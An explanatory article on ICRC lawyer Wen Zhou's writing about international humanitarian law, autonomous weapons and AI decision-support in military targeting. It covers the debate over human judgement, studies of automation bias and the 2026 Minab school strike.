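# Wen Zhou on international humanitarian law, autonomous weapons and AI in military decisions

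## Who is Wen Zhou, and what is her subject?

Wen Zhou is an international lawyer at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva-based humanitarian organisation that helps victims of war and promotes the law protecting them. That law, international humanitarian law (IHL), limits how armies and armed groups may fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. Zhou specialises in how IHL applies to new technology, including satellites, cyber operations, autonomous weapons and military AI. Her main text on AI is an August 2024 blog post, which she wrote with Anna Rosalie Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy of International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights. They argue that AI may inform the legal decisions behind an attack but must not replace human judgement in them.

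Zhou has published very little on AI under her own name. Much of what a reader might take for her view is the ICRC's, from texts she may or may not have helped draft, so distinguishing her statements from the ICRC's matters more than usual.

### Career

Zhou holds a bachelor's degree in law and a doctorate in international law from Peking University, and a master's in European law from the University of Paris I Panthéon-Sorbonne. According to the ICRC's contributor page *Wen Zhou*, she worked as associate legal counsel at the World Bank in Washington and as an assistant professor of law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in Beijing. She then joined the ICRC and headed the legal department of its East Asia delegation, also in Beijing.

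In 2018 she moved to headquarters in Geneva, where she worked in the Arms and Conduct of Hostilities Unit until 2024. Her work there covered disarmament, outer space, military AI, autonomous weapons and legal reviews, in which a state checks whether it can lawfully use a new weapon before doing so.

She now works on the ICRC's global initiative to win political commitment to IHL, which began in September 2024. The ICRC says more than 160 states have taken part in the consultations and 111 formally support the initiative. It announced the resulting guidance on 3 November in *More than 160 states developed practical steps to uphold humanity in war* (2026). The ICRC's *Drawing humanity's red line* (2026) is about a high-level conference due to take place in Jordan on 7 December.

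Zhou leads one of the initiative's seven workstreams, on information and communication technology, which covers cyber operations and the digital systems civilians depend on. The ICRC co-chairs it with Ghana, Luxembourg, Mexico and Switzerland, and the five published a first draft of their conclusions on 1 April 2026. The final document was still forthcoming in July, according to the ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026). AI is a peripheral topic in this field. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on AI in the military domain lists cyber operations as one of three military uses of AI that raise particular concern, alongside autonomous weapons and decision-support systems.

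### Four signed posts, one of them about AI

Zhou has written or co-written four posts on the ICRC's Humanitarian Law and Policy blog. The earliest, *IEDs and the Mine Ban Convention* (17 September 2019), written with Andrea Raab, argues that the treaty banning anti-personnel mines covers improvised mines as fully as factory-made ones. The treaty's definition depends on whether the presence, proximity or contact of a person sets the device off, not on who built it. Other rules govern roadside bombs that somebody detonates by remote control. Zhou and Raab also cite the drafting history, in which states rejected a proposal to name improvised devices in the text because they thought the definition already covered them.

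The second post, *War, law and outer space* (15 August 2023), is about satellites. Zhou (2023) argues that existing law restricts attacks on them. Many satellites serve both soldiers and civilians, so an army that plans to disable one has to consider the debris and the harm to civilian services that rely on it. The ICRC itself could be affected, because about 2,600 of its field vehicles carry satellite tracking equipment.

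The AI post followed on 29 August 2024, in Zhou's last year in the arms unit. Zhou and Greipl (2024) opened a series on the blog with *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, arguing that AI should support but never replace the people who decide on attacks.

The most recent is *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*, from 23 April 2026. In it, Zhou (2026) warns against reading "attack" so narrowly that the law offers little protection when a cyber operation shuts down a hospital network without breaking anything. She adds that leaving civilian data unprotected could open a significant gap. She mentions AI only in passing, as something that may increase the scale and speed of such operations.

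One of the four posts is about AI, and Zhou co-wrote it. In each of the other three, she takes a technology that seems to have outpaced the law and argues that the old rules still apply, because they depend on what a weapon does and whom it harms. The AI post also starts from the view that existing law applies, and nobody in that debate seriously doubts that IHL covers an air strike planned with software. The dispute is over who has to do the legal thinking, and a rule about that is harder to find in the text of a treaty.

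*The Shaping of International Rules on AI and AI Governance* (2025) might look like Zhou's work, but it is a speech by Balthasar Staehelin, the personal envoy of the ICRC's president and head of its East Asia delegation. He delivered it for the ICRC at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, China, on 9 November 2025. It is therefore evidence of the ICRC's views, but not of Zhou's in particular. She has no known public talk or interview on autonomous weapons. The ICRC sent her colleague Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser, to a panel on unmanned systems at the World Peace Forum in July 2026.

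### What the ICRC's word is worth

The ICRC is legally an association under the Swiss Civil Code, but it has a status equivalent to that of an international organisation. It was founded in 1863, and states adopted the first Geneva Convention on its initiative the next year, according to the ICRC's *Our mandate and mission*. The four Geneva Conventions of 1949 now bind every state. More than three-quarters of states have also joined the first two Additional Protocols, which codify the rules protecting civilians from the effects of fighting.

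Only states can adopt such treaties. Under the statutes of the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, the ICRC's role is to "prepare any development" of the law. This means consulting governments on whether they could agree on new rules, and writing drafts for them to negotiate (ICRC, 2017). It wrote the first drafts of the Geneva Conventions, which states then revised and adopted. It also reminds warring parties of their obligations. The ICRC therefore has more experience with IHL than almost anyone, but a government can disagree with its view of what the law requires without breaking any rule.

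The ICRC's texts also differ in authority. An institutional position gives the organisation's considered view, and diplomats can quote it as such. For example, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), first issued in October 2025, sets out the ICRC's reading of the law and calls for a new treaty. A signed blog post carries less authority. The ICRC describes the blog as a place for "timely analysis and debate", and Greipl wrote from an academic institution outside the ICRC.

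An earlier ICRC biography, also titled *Wen Zhou*, lists among her duties "coordinating, developing and representing" the organisation's legal and policy positions, particularly on military space operations and legal reviews. A post by someone in that job probably stays close to the organisation's official positions.

Zhou's own posts vary in how firmly they state a legal position. In 2023 she wrote that "in the ICRC's view" the rules on attacks apply to operations that disable a satellite without physically damaging it. By 2026 she was running a process that belongs partly to states, and she presented nearly the same point about computer systems as an open question. She leaned towards the protective answer but said she was not trying to give a definitive one. This does not necessarily mean she had changed her mind, since she was still writing as an ICRC legal adviser, but about a consultation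 that had not yet settled its conclusions.

The central claim of the AI post is also the ICRC's own position. In its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) on the conflict in the Middle East, the ICRC states that commanders may use AI tools but should treat the results as information, not as a legal assessment of the attack. But each of Zhou and Greipl's more specific suggestions needs its own support before anyone can call it ICRC policy.

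The ICRC's working methods influence all these texts. It prefers to raise violations with the parties in confidence, and goes public only if the violations are major and repeated, its evidence is solid, private efforts have failed and publicity would help the victims. That may be why its lawyers tend to write about "militaries" in general. Zhou and Greipl don't name any targeting system in use or any particular strike, so readers who want to test their argument against events have to find examples elsewhere.

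### The rules on attacks

IHL applies once an armed conflict exists, whoever started it. The UN Charter separately governs whether a state was entitled to go to war, as the ICRC's *What is international humanitarian law* explains. Three IHL rules govern attacks: distinction, proportionality and precautions. They appear in Articles 48, 51 and 57 of the First Additional Protocol. They are also customary law, so they bind armed groups and states that never joined the Protocol.

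A single decision can involve all three. Suppose rockets are landing on a brigade, and its commander suspects that the launcher is a lorry parked beside a block of flats.

The first rule, distinction, allows the commander to direct an attack only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. The lorry is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A rocket launcher easily meets this test, unlike a bakery van. The ICRC holds that the attacker must reach reasonable certainty about the target case by case.

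Even if it is a launcher, proportionality forbids the attack when the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". That harm includes harm to the people in the flats and foreseeable effects further away, such as a hospital losing its water supply because the blast cut a main. The treaty gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against rockets stopped, so the commander has to make a judgement.

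The rule on precautions governs how the commander reaches a decision. The commander must take constant care to spare civilians, and must take every feasible step to verify the target and reduce the harm. Here that could mean taking a second look from another angle, using a smaller munition or warning the residents in advance. The duty continues after the order, so the commander must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the lorry is a bakery van.

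### A tool that advises and a weapon that strikes

AI can enter this decision in two different ways. The first is through an AI decision-support system (AI DSS), a computer tool that gives people analyses, recommendations or predictions. Staehelin describes systems that combine satellite imagery, sensor data and social media feeds, and that may, for instance, classify possible targets in drone footage. In the commander's case, the software might mark the lorry as a probable launcher, estimate how far the blast would reach and suggest a munition. A person must still order any strike, so the commander can ask for another source, wait until the street is empty, or decide that the lorry is not worth the risk to the flats.

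An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. With an AWS, the commander may never see the lorry. The brigade might launch a loitering munition, which circles over an area until it finds something to hit, and give it a target profile, which is a general description of a launcher, such as its shape and heat signature. The munition strikes when its sensors find a match. The ICRC stresses that the user therefore cannot determine beforehand what it will hit, or exactly when and where. Before launch, the commander has to ask every question they would have asked about this lorry beside these flats, but about any vehicle that might fit the profile, anywhere in the search area, for as long as the munition flies.

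An AWS may use AI but does not need it, and simple versions have existed for a long time. The ICRC counts certain ship-defence and vehicle-protection systems as AWS, along with mines, which it calls "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons. By that definition, Zhou had already written about an autonomous weapon in 2019, without using the term. A missile that steers itself towards a target someone has already chosen is not an AWS, however advanced its navigation. Most AWS in use today fire at objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a human supervisor who can intervene.

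An AI DSS is not a weapon, and the ICRC leaves such tools outside its position paper on AWS. Yet the same image-recognition program could in principle be used in either, to advise a person through a screen or to pick the target for a warhead. The difference is that with an AI DSS, a person makes a decision between the match and the strike, though that person may contribute very little. A commander with half a minute and no second source may simply approve whatever the software has marked, which is the danger Zhou and Greipl meant by a "human rubber stamp".

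## Why would the law of war require human judgement in an attack?

Zhou and Greipl object to the rubber stamp on legal grounds. Their argument takes up a single paragraph of the 2024 post and has four steps:

1. IHL binds the parties to a conflict, which ultimately means human beings.
2. Those human beings must comply with it and answer for violations.
3. So human beings must exercise judgement in legal determinations, such as whether an attack is lawful.
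4. So a machine's output may inform that judgement but must not replace it.

Hardly anyone disputes the first two steps, but the third doesn't follow from them, because someone can be responsible for an attack without having judged it. A dog's owner is responsible for its bites without having decided on any of them, and a government is responsible for what its soldiers do without its ministers' knowledge. Zhou and Greipl introduce the third step with "hence", but the argument needs another premise. Most of the legal dispute is about whether IHL contains one.

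Later in the post, they give a separate reason, which is that the evaluations IHL calls for are contextual and qualitative, and that nobody can convert them into formulas or numerical values. This is a claim about what machines can do, so it could go out of date. A system that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write the formula, and people can test how well it performs. The argument from responsibility would apply even to an excellent machine, so the case for human judgement relies more on that argument.

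Staehelin, speaking for the ICRC in Wuzhen, gave a third reason. He said IHL requires "human judgement and human determination" because a machine cannot make judgement calls about the sanctity of human life. This is a moral reason for a legal claim, so even if it is right, it may not show what the treaties require. Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, similarly holds that legal and ethical barriers to delegating life-and-death decisions would remain even if machines matched or outperformed people. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, challenges critiques of this kind, which object to the weapons because they are not human.

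### The missing premise

The ICRC's October 2025 position paper covers much of what the post leaves out. It is an institutional text, so it is not evidence of Zhou's personal view. It deals with AWS and sets ethics aside.

The ICRC reasons that states and armed groups are abstractions, so people have to apply the law on their behalf. Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol places some duties on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", including assessing beforehand whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive. In the ICRC's view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but a person must determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the machines' work is good enough to rely on. In a summary added in 2026, the ICRC writes that the rules on attacks "presuppose context-specific human judgement", which people cannot delegate to machine processes.

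This is easy to apply when one decision leads to one strike on a known target. But the user of an AWS doesn't choose what will trigger a strike, and one activation may lead to several strikes, so it is unclear whether the attack is the activation, each strike or the whole operation. The Protocol's definition of attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary" doesn't settle this, and the ICRC acknowledges that views diverge. The ICRC's view is that an attack occurs each time the weapon selects and engages something, and that it begins when a person activates the weapon. Combined with Article 57, this means the user must assess every possible strike before activation and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and the strike.

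Human responsibility implies human judgement of each attack only if two conditions hold. The law must require the assessment itself as well as a lawful result, and every possible strike must count as an attack that the user has to assess. Article 57 gives good support for the first condition.

The second has less support. One of the ICRC's reasons is that humans must make the assessments and can make them only before activation, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. The ICRC also cites a precedent, the amended protocol on mines to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty run by consensus. Under that protocol, several rules that usually govern attacks apply from the moment someone lays the mine. This is independent support, but it comes from special rules that states negotiated for one kind of weapon.

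### Six hours over four square kilometres

In an invented case, an army expects enemy troops to pass the edge of a town in covered lorries, many of them requisitioned from local firms. At six in the morning, a commander activates an AWS for six hours over a square two kilometres on each side. The target profile describes the lorry's shape and heat signature. The commander knows that a curfew keeps civilians off the roads until eight. After that, farmers drive to market, and by nine o'clock families are leaving town in lorries of the same model.

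Under the rule of distinction, the commander must judge at six whether everything that matches the profile will be a military objective when the weapon strikes it. That may be a fair assumption until eight, but by nine the profile also fits the families' lorries. The ICRC gives a very similar example, of a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over.

A requisitioned lorry is a military objective only while the enemy is using it or is about to, so better image recognition would not solve this problem. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a bus that carries soldiers for a time and then goes back to carrying only civilians. A sensor could identify that bus perfectly and the strike would still hit a civilian object, because the bus looks the same after its legal status changes. On the ICRC's reading, activating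 a weapon when the user can reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it is an indiscriminate attack. The commander in the example knew about the market traffic, so the six-hour activation would be unlawful even if the weapon happened to hit only soldiers.

Limiting the type of target deals with most of this problem. Suppose the commander replaces the lorry profile with a tank profile. A tank is a military objective by nature, meaning that it counts as one regardless of how it is being used at the time, and civilians rarely drive anything that resembles one.

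Proportionality is still a problem, because the commander must compare the expected civilian harm with the military advantage of a strike without knowing where or when it will happen. Striking a tank on an empty road at half past six may endanger no civilians, but by nine the tank may be at a crossroads beside a line of cars. The advantage changes too, since destroying a tank on its way to the front may matter more than destroying one that is withdrawing. The commander also cannot average over the morning and use a harmless strike to offset a terrible one. The ICRC's position is that the commander must weigh the advantage of each strike separately unless the strikes form part of one finite operation, such as an assault on the several radars of an air-defence system.

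Limits on area and duration make the comparison possible again. The commander could shrink the zone from four square kilometres to one square kilometre of open road, leaving out the crossroads, and cut the operation from six hours to two by ending it at eight. This would reduce the exposure to a twelfth of the original and keep only the part with the fewest civilians. A cap on the number of strikes would also limit the harm a mistake could do.

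Precautions depend on what happens after six. Suppose shelling starts at seven and families flee in spite of the curfew. The commander still has a duty to call off the attack, but cannot do so without a communications link to the weapon. Live supervision and a working means of deactivation would make this possible. The ICRC adds that a built-in safety feature, such as a self-deactivation mechanism, does not fulfil the duty on its own. If the army could feasibly use another weapon that lets a person intervene before the strike, the rules may require it to.

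With these limits, the commander can judge at six what the weapon is likely to do. Yang adds that limits set at the planning stage help to show afterwards that people made the calculations IHL requires. Nobody approves each strike, and the ICRC doesn't say that anybody must. Its reading of the law allows for autonomous weapons, provided the user can foresee their effects well enough to judge them.

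### Does existing law already require this?

No treaty article explicitly says that a human must decide on each attack, but the ICRC derives this requirement from Article 57, which binds the parties to the Protocol even while they disagree about its meaning. Jensen (2020), in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, found no consensus in what states had said on the question and concluded that the law does not currently require a human decision to select and engage targets. That conclusion would follow if the requirement were a separate new rule, because states would first have to accept it. But the ICRC is interpreting an existing rule, so disagreement among states leaves the interpretation open.

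The United States makes a more careful case in its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General. Like Zhou and Greipl, it starts from the principle that IHL imposes obligations on people and parties, not on machines, but it draws a different conclusion. It argues that because the weapon does not have to comply with IHL, the weapon need not make legal determinations. The weapon may make factual ones, including whether to fire, and the person complies by relying on it in good faith, on the information available at the time, and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the autonomous function is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is.

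The American view also rests on state practice. Militaries have for decades used weapons that select and engage targets, such as the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles approaching a ship. The United States argues that this has caused no legal controversy, and that IHL may even encourage such weapons where they are more precise. But the ICRC cites the same kind of system as evidence of the limits that militaries already impose on AWS. Decades of Phalanx use are weak evidence about the legality of a weapon that hunts lorries near a town.

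In the six-hour case, good trial results, an urgent threat and the lack of a better weapon would all count in the commander's favour under the American test. The ICRC would treat the activation as unlawful, however urgent the threat, if the commander could reasonably expect a civilian lorry to trigger a strike. The practical difference may be small, because the United States also expects feasible precautions. These may include changing the hours when a weapon operates, which could rule out operating it after eight.

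It also distinguishes human judgement from human control. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve strikes controls the weapon but exercises little if any judgement. Zhou and Greipl would presumably agree, since they call this kind of approval a rubber stamp.

In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani describe the American position in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which drafts and debates possible rules on AWS. They report that American delegates said in March 2025 and again in March 2026 that existing IHL does not require fixed standards of human control. In 2026 the delegates proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. By Mako and Al-Thani's account, the United States still accepts that IHL requires human judgement in distinction, proportionality and precautions, but rejects a fixed standard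 for how people exercise that judgement.

Israel went further at the GGE's session of 31 August to 4 September 2026. Its delegate said that IHL does not require human determination, according to an automatic transcript of the debate (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). Israel wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome rather than the decision-making process behind it.

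That is hard to reconcile with the rule on proportionality, which compares the harm *expected* with the advantage *anticipated*. An attack can break this rule without hurting any bystander, or comply with it despite deaths that nobody could have foreseen. Legality therefore depends on somebody's assessment before the attack. The United Kingdom argued in the same debate that Article 57 requires judgements about expected effects and anticipated advantage.

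Israel has a stronger argument when it says that people can exercise judgement beforehand, through a weapon's design and the planning of a mission. The ICRC accepts much of this. Earlier that afternoon its delegate had told the meeting that IHL requires humans to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The ICRC does not consider this a new rule, because users already have to anticipate, direct and limit what their weapons do. It also noted that the draft set no maximum area or duration. Four square kilometres for six hours might be acceptable over an empty stretch of sea.

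Other delegations disagreed about whether a judgement made before activation is enough. Norway said it is not always enough, because the duty of constant care requires people to reassess as circumstances change. Singapore objected to wording that would require people to be able to act on their judgement throughout the operation. It took this to mean constant human control, which is impossible when an air-defence system has seconds to respond. Norway replied that the wording means only that someone must be able to apply a fresh judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A commander who sees the families on the road at seven and has no way to stop the weapon may have taken every care but still lacks the capacity to act.

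States can read the GGE's wording on human judgement as a statement of law or as practical advice. In 2019 the GGE affirmed that human judgement is "essential" to ensuring that the use of AWS complies with international law. The CCW GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems)'s *Rolling Text* (2025) described "context-appropriate human judgement and control" as "needed" for compliance. According to the *CCW Report* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, the chair had moved this phrase from the part of the draft on existing IHL obligations to the part on obligations specific to these weapons. The position of a phrase in a negotiating draft is weak evidence of what the law is, but the move suggests that states had not agreed that IHL already contained the requirement.

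The ICRC concedes that states differ on which limits follow from existing IHL, and gives this as a reason for a new treaty. In the working paper of August 2026, it also acknowledges that some of the restrictions it wants would add to existing law, including a rule confining AWS to military objectives by nature. On the ICRC's reading, the commander in the invented case is already legally required not to send the weapon after lorries while civilians are driving the same model nearby, but a rule against ever using it on lorries would be new.

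## What do Zhou and Greipl say about AI that advises on targets?

Zhou and Greipl's 2024 post is mostly about how a person using an AI decision support system (DSS) might end up approving its recommendations without scrutiny, and how armies could prevent this.

Zhou and Greipl are mainly concerned with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Such a system filters the data and ranks what is left, so it influences what the commander sees before the commander has judged anything.

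### How the advice can go wrong

Zhou and Greipl write that AI tools make unforeseen errors more likely, though they give no error rate and no comparison with staff working without AI. One cause they identify is that machine learning works best on cases like those in its training data. Such cases are rare in war because conditions keep changing and the enemy tries to deceive.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a program flags nine in ten lorries that carry rocket launchers, but also one in twenty ordinary lorries. In trials where half the lorries carry launchers, 18 flags out of 19 are right. In a town where ten of 1,000 lorries carry launchers, the program flags nine of those ten and about fifty ordinary lorries, so more than five flags in six are wrong even though its error rates haven't changed. An officer who knows only the trial results would trust the program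 far too much, even if the enemy disguises nothing.

Some errors repeatedly affect the same groups of people, and the post mentions bias by age, gender, ethnicity and disability. Greipl later gave an example in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). Software that looks for threats in how people walk may flag a disabled civilian because its training data included few people who move that way. If the officer also finds the movement suspicious, nobody is likely to catch the mistake.

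Errors can also spread when several tools contribute to one decision. One program might label the lorry beside the flats a launcher, a second might rank it as an urgent threat because of that label, and a third might recommend a munition. The commander would see three outputs that agree, even though the second and third rely on the first program's label, which may be wrong.

Machine learning makes such a guess hard to challenge, since users often can't tell how the system reached it. A commander can ask a human analyst why the lorry looks like a launcher, but a score of 0.9 on a screen gives little basis for questioning it. People also tend to rely too much on a machine's output, a tendency called automation bias. Zhou and Greipl consider this especially acute under time pressure, and armies want these systems partly in order to decide faster. Faster decisions can leave commanders too little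 time to check the output, so they end up approving it without proper scrutiny.

They also think that AI does well at tasks whose goals can be expressed mathematically, such as choosing a weapon or positioning forces, but that the assessments IHL requires cannot be expressed this way. These categories overlap, because choosing a weapon is itself part of taking precautions. A program can calculate which of three bombs would damage the flats least, but somebody still has to decide how much risk to the residents is acceptable if the smallest bomb might miss the launcher.

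Zhou and Greipl argue that AI cannot improve a targeting policy that breaks IHL, and may just spread the harm faster and more widely. For example, if an army treated every man of fighting age in a district as a target, better software would put more of these men on its target list.

The settings people choose for a tool matter in a similar way. Israel's military used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search databases for suspected combatants, and early reports said operators had only seconds to decide on each strike. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think that account is probably wrong. They attribute how the military used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders accepted. If they are right, giving each operator more time would have solved little, because commanders had already decided how much doubt to tolerate.

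### Benefits and safeguards

Zhou and Greipl don't oppose these tools. Software can search public sources for signs of where civilians are, faster and more thoroughly than staff could. It can also recommend weapons and methods of attack that reduce the harm to them. Zhou and Greipl urge armies to invest in AI built specifically to protect civilians, which hardly exists. Such a system might recognise a red cross on a roof, or map how a town's infrastructure connects, so that planners know which hospital would lose power if they hit a particular substation. All of this needs good data, and Zhou and Greipl doubt that militaries are investing enough in it.

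The first safeguard Zhou and Greipl propose is legal review. If a weapon incorporates an AI decision support system (AI DSS), or an army expects to use the two together, the review of the weapon should cover the software. They also want states to consider reviewing every AI DSS that contributes to decisions on force, "at a minimum as a matter of policy or good practice". The cautious wording makes sense because an AI DSS is not itself a weapon, and the duty to review new weapons may not extend to it. Reviewers would have to consider how people use the tool under time pressure, so good accuracy in a laboratory would not be enough.

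Users must be able to understand and question an output, so they need enough time to deliberate and data from another source to check it against. Armies may also have to limit a tool to defined tasks or contexts, for instance by allowing a launcher detector in open desert but not in a town.

Zhou and Greipl urge more caution when software recommends a course of action or predicts behaviour, for example by estimating the risk that a particular person poses. Relying on such an output could be unlawful, depending on the training data. They suggest constraints on systems that keep learning during use, because these are especially unpredictable. A lawyer's review of such a system may also become outdated, since the version advising the commander is no longer the one the lawyer examined. The only absolute ban they propose is on AI decision support systems in the command and control of nuclear weapons.

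The post draws on two reports from 2024, one from an expert consultation and the other the ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, by Arthur Holland Michel, a consultant to the organisation. It takes from them technical measures to make systems more predictable, more understandable and less biased, and other measures to help people engage critically with the output. Holland Michel's report also covers support tools without AI, and tools that only display or summarise information. It stresses that support systems strongly influence decisions without making them. Even a tool that recommends nothing can affect a decision. If a summary leaves out a school next to the target, the commander loses the chance to consider it.

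The post says little about how much the safeguards would slow decisions. The United States uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine intelligence and plan strikes. According to Kahn and colleagues, it allowed twenty people in one Army corps to match a targeting cell from the Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. An army could use some of the time it saves to deliberate, but commanders may prefer to use it for more targets, and there are also far fewer people to notice a mistake. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that armies mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

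### How often do people follow bad advice?

Automation bias is easier to measure than most of these risks. In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from a 2022 survey that two of the researchers had run in nine countries.

Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or enemy. In most rounds they then received a second opinion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the advice was right, and whether to describe the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

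In the easier rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the public in 9.0%. Both figures look low partly because the totals appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. When the researchers modelled only the rounds with wrong AI advice, they estimated rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

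Both groups also failed to switch to the AI's correct answer in about 45% of the rounds. This figure is hard to interpret because the measure can't separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their own first answers.

Cadets changed their minds about as often on the advice of a human analyst (6.1% of cases) as on the advice of an AI (6.5%). The description of the adviser mattered more: they switched in 8.5% of cases when it was described as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when it was not. Some of what looks like automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to a trusted adviser, a problem armies had long before AI.

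Training might help, but the experiment can't show that training caused the difference, since West Point also selects its students and these cadets volunteered. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The test was also easier in one respect than working in a real targeting cell, because participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, while an officer working through a list of suggested targets sees the machine's answer first.

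Better software may not solve this. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) cite an earlier review in which people made significantly more of these errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation of varying accuracy. People who use a tool that is nearly always right get little practice in spotting its mistakes. After case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and military air defence, Kahn and colleagues also concluded that the bias can lead otherwise knowledgeable users to make obvious errors.

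The evidence supports Zhou and Greipl more strongly on whether the bias exists than on how large it is in war. It doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure, which their rubber-stamp argument relies on most.

### Are human commanders any better?

People make fatal mistakes without AI. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the result. If relying on software would have saved those passengers, anyone who defends a rule that puts human judgement first needs to justify the deaths it may lead to.

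There is little direct evidence on whether AI or human analysts do better. The Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The technology is changing fast, so these older figures probably understate what current systems can do. They also cover only object recognition, which is just one part of deciding whether to attack.

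Zhou and Greipl accept that careful use of AI may improve compliance with IHL, and they propose using it to support human decisions. This works well enough for the *Vincennes*, since a crew that listened to its combat system would still have been exercising judgement. It is less convincing for a machine that performs better without a human than with one. In that case they would have to rely on the argument from responsibility, which would not reassure anyone concerned with the number of casualties.

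Greipl went further in her 2025 post, which is evidence of her own later view, not Zhou's. She argues that lawyers have imagined an ideal decision-maker who is perfectly rational and in control of every tool. If the law required that and machines could provide it, people would have no obvious place in the decision. She responds that neither humans nor machines are neutral. Developers build their assumptions into the software, which then influences what its users notice and trust, so comparing a human alone with a machine alone overlooks how the two work together.

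Greipl also doubts some of the safeguards that she and Zhou had proposed a year earlier. Restrictions such as time to deliberate may reduce the risk, she writes, but "are unlikely to be sufficient". She wants systems to be scrutinized from the decision to invest in them through to evaluation after their use. She remains hopeful about some kinds of AI, including systems that might help commanders manage their emotions.

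This is a good reply to anyone who thinks machines are objective, but it doesn't settle whether commanders with AI harm fewer civilians than commanders without it. To find out, armies would have to investigate what their strikes did. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such investigations matter more than whether a human or a machine decides, because without them nobody can tell whether the tools make things better or worse. The safeguards in the 2024 post all apply before or during the decision, and none requires checking the results of a strike.

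### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor counts 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children, while other counts reach about 180. US officials have confirmed American involvement to several news organisations. Using Maven, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. Zhou has made no known comment on the school strike, but it is a hard test of the argument she made with Greipl.

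Most reports trace the mistake to an old record. According to a letter of 24 July from Senator Kaine's office (2026), Defense Intelligence Agency data showed the building as part of a military base, and the building went onto a list of targets prepared in advance. An analyst had questioned the assessment as early as 2019, according to the same letter. Investigators found that the military had missed an analyst's note and that its systems did not communicate with each other, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

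This looks like the cascade that Zhou and Greipl describe, except that it began with a record that people were supposed to keep up to date. Their remedy, checking against another source, might well have worked, because public information showed a school on the site and satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Having a second person read the same old record would not have counted as such a check. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers who had only the outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

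Another report points away from automation bias. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform to verify old intelligence again, for the sake of "expediency". If this is right, people trusted the software too little when its warnings could have saved the school. Haste would still be to blame, as Zhou and Greipl feared, but a rule against relying too much on machines would not have helped.

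Accounts of AI's role in the strike conflict. According to IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026), an unreleased Pentagon review reportedly lists reliance on Palantir's system as a contributing cause, along with outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on civilian harm. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Semafor's sources blame people rather than the AI.

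Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also reports that a UN mission found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision. That may well be true, but a human can approve a recommendation without scrutinizing it.

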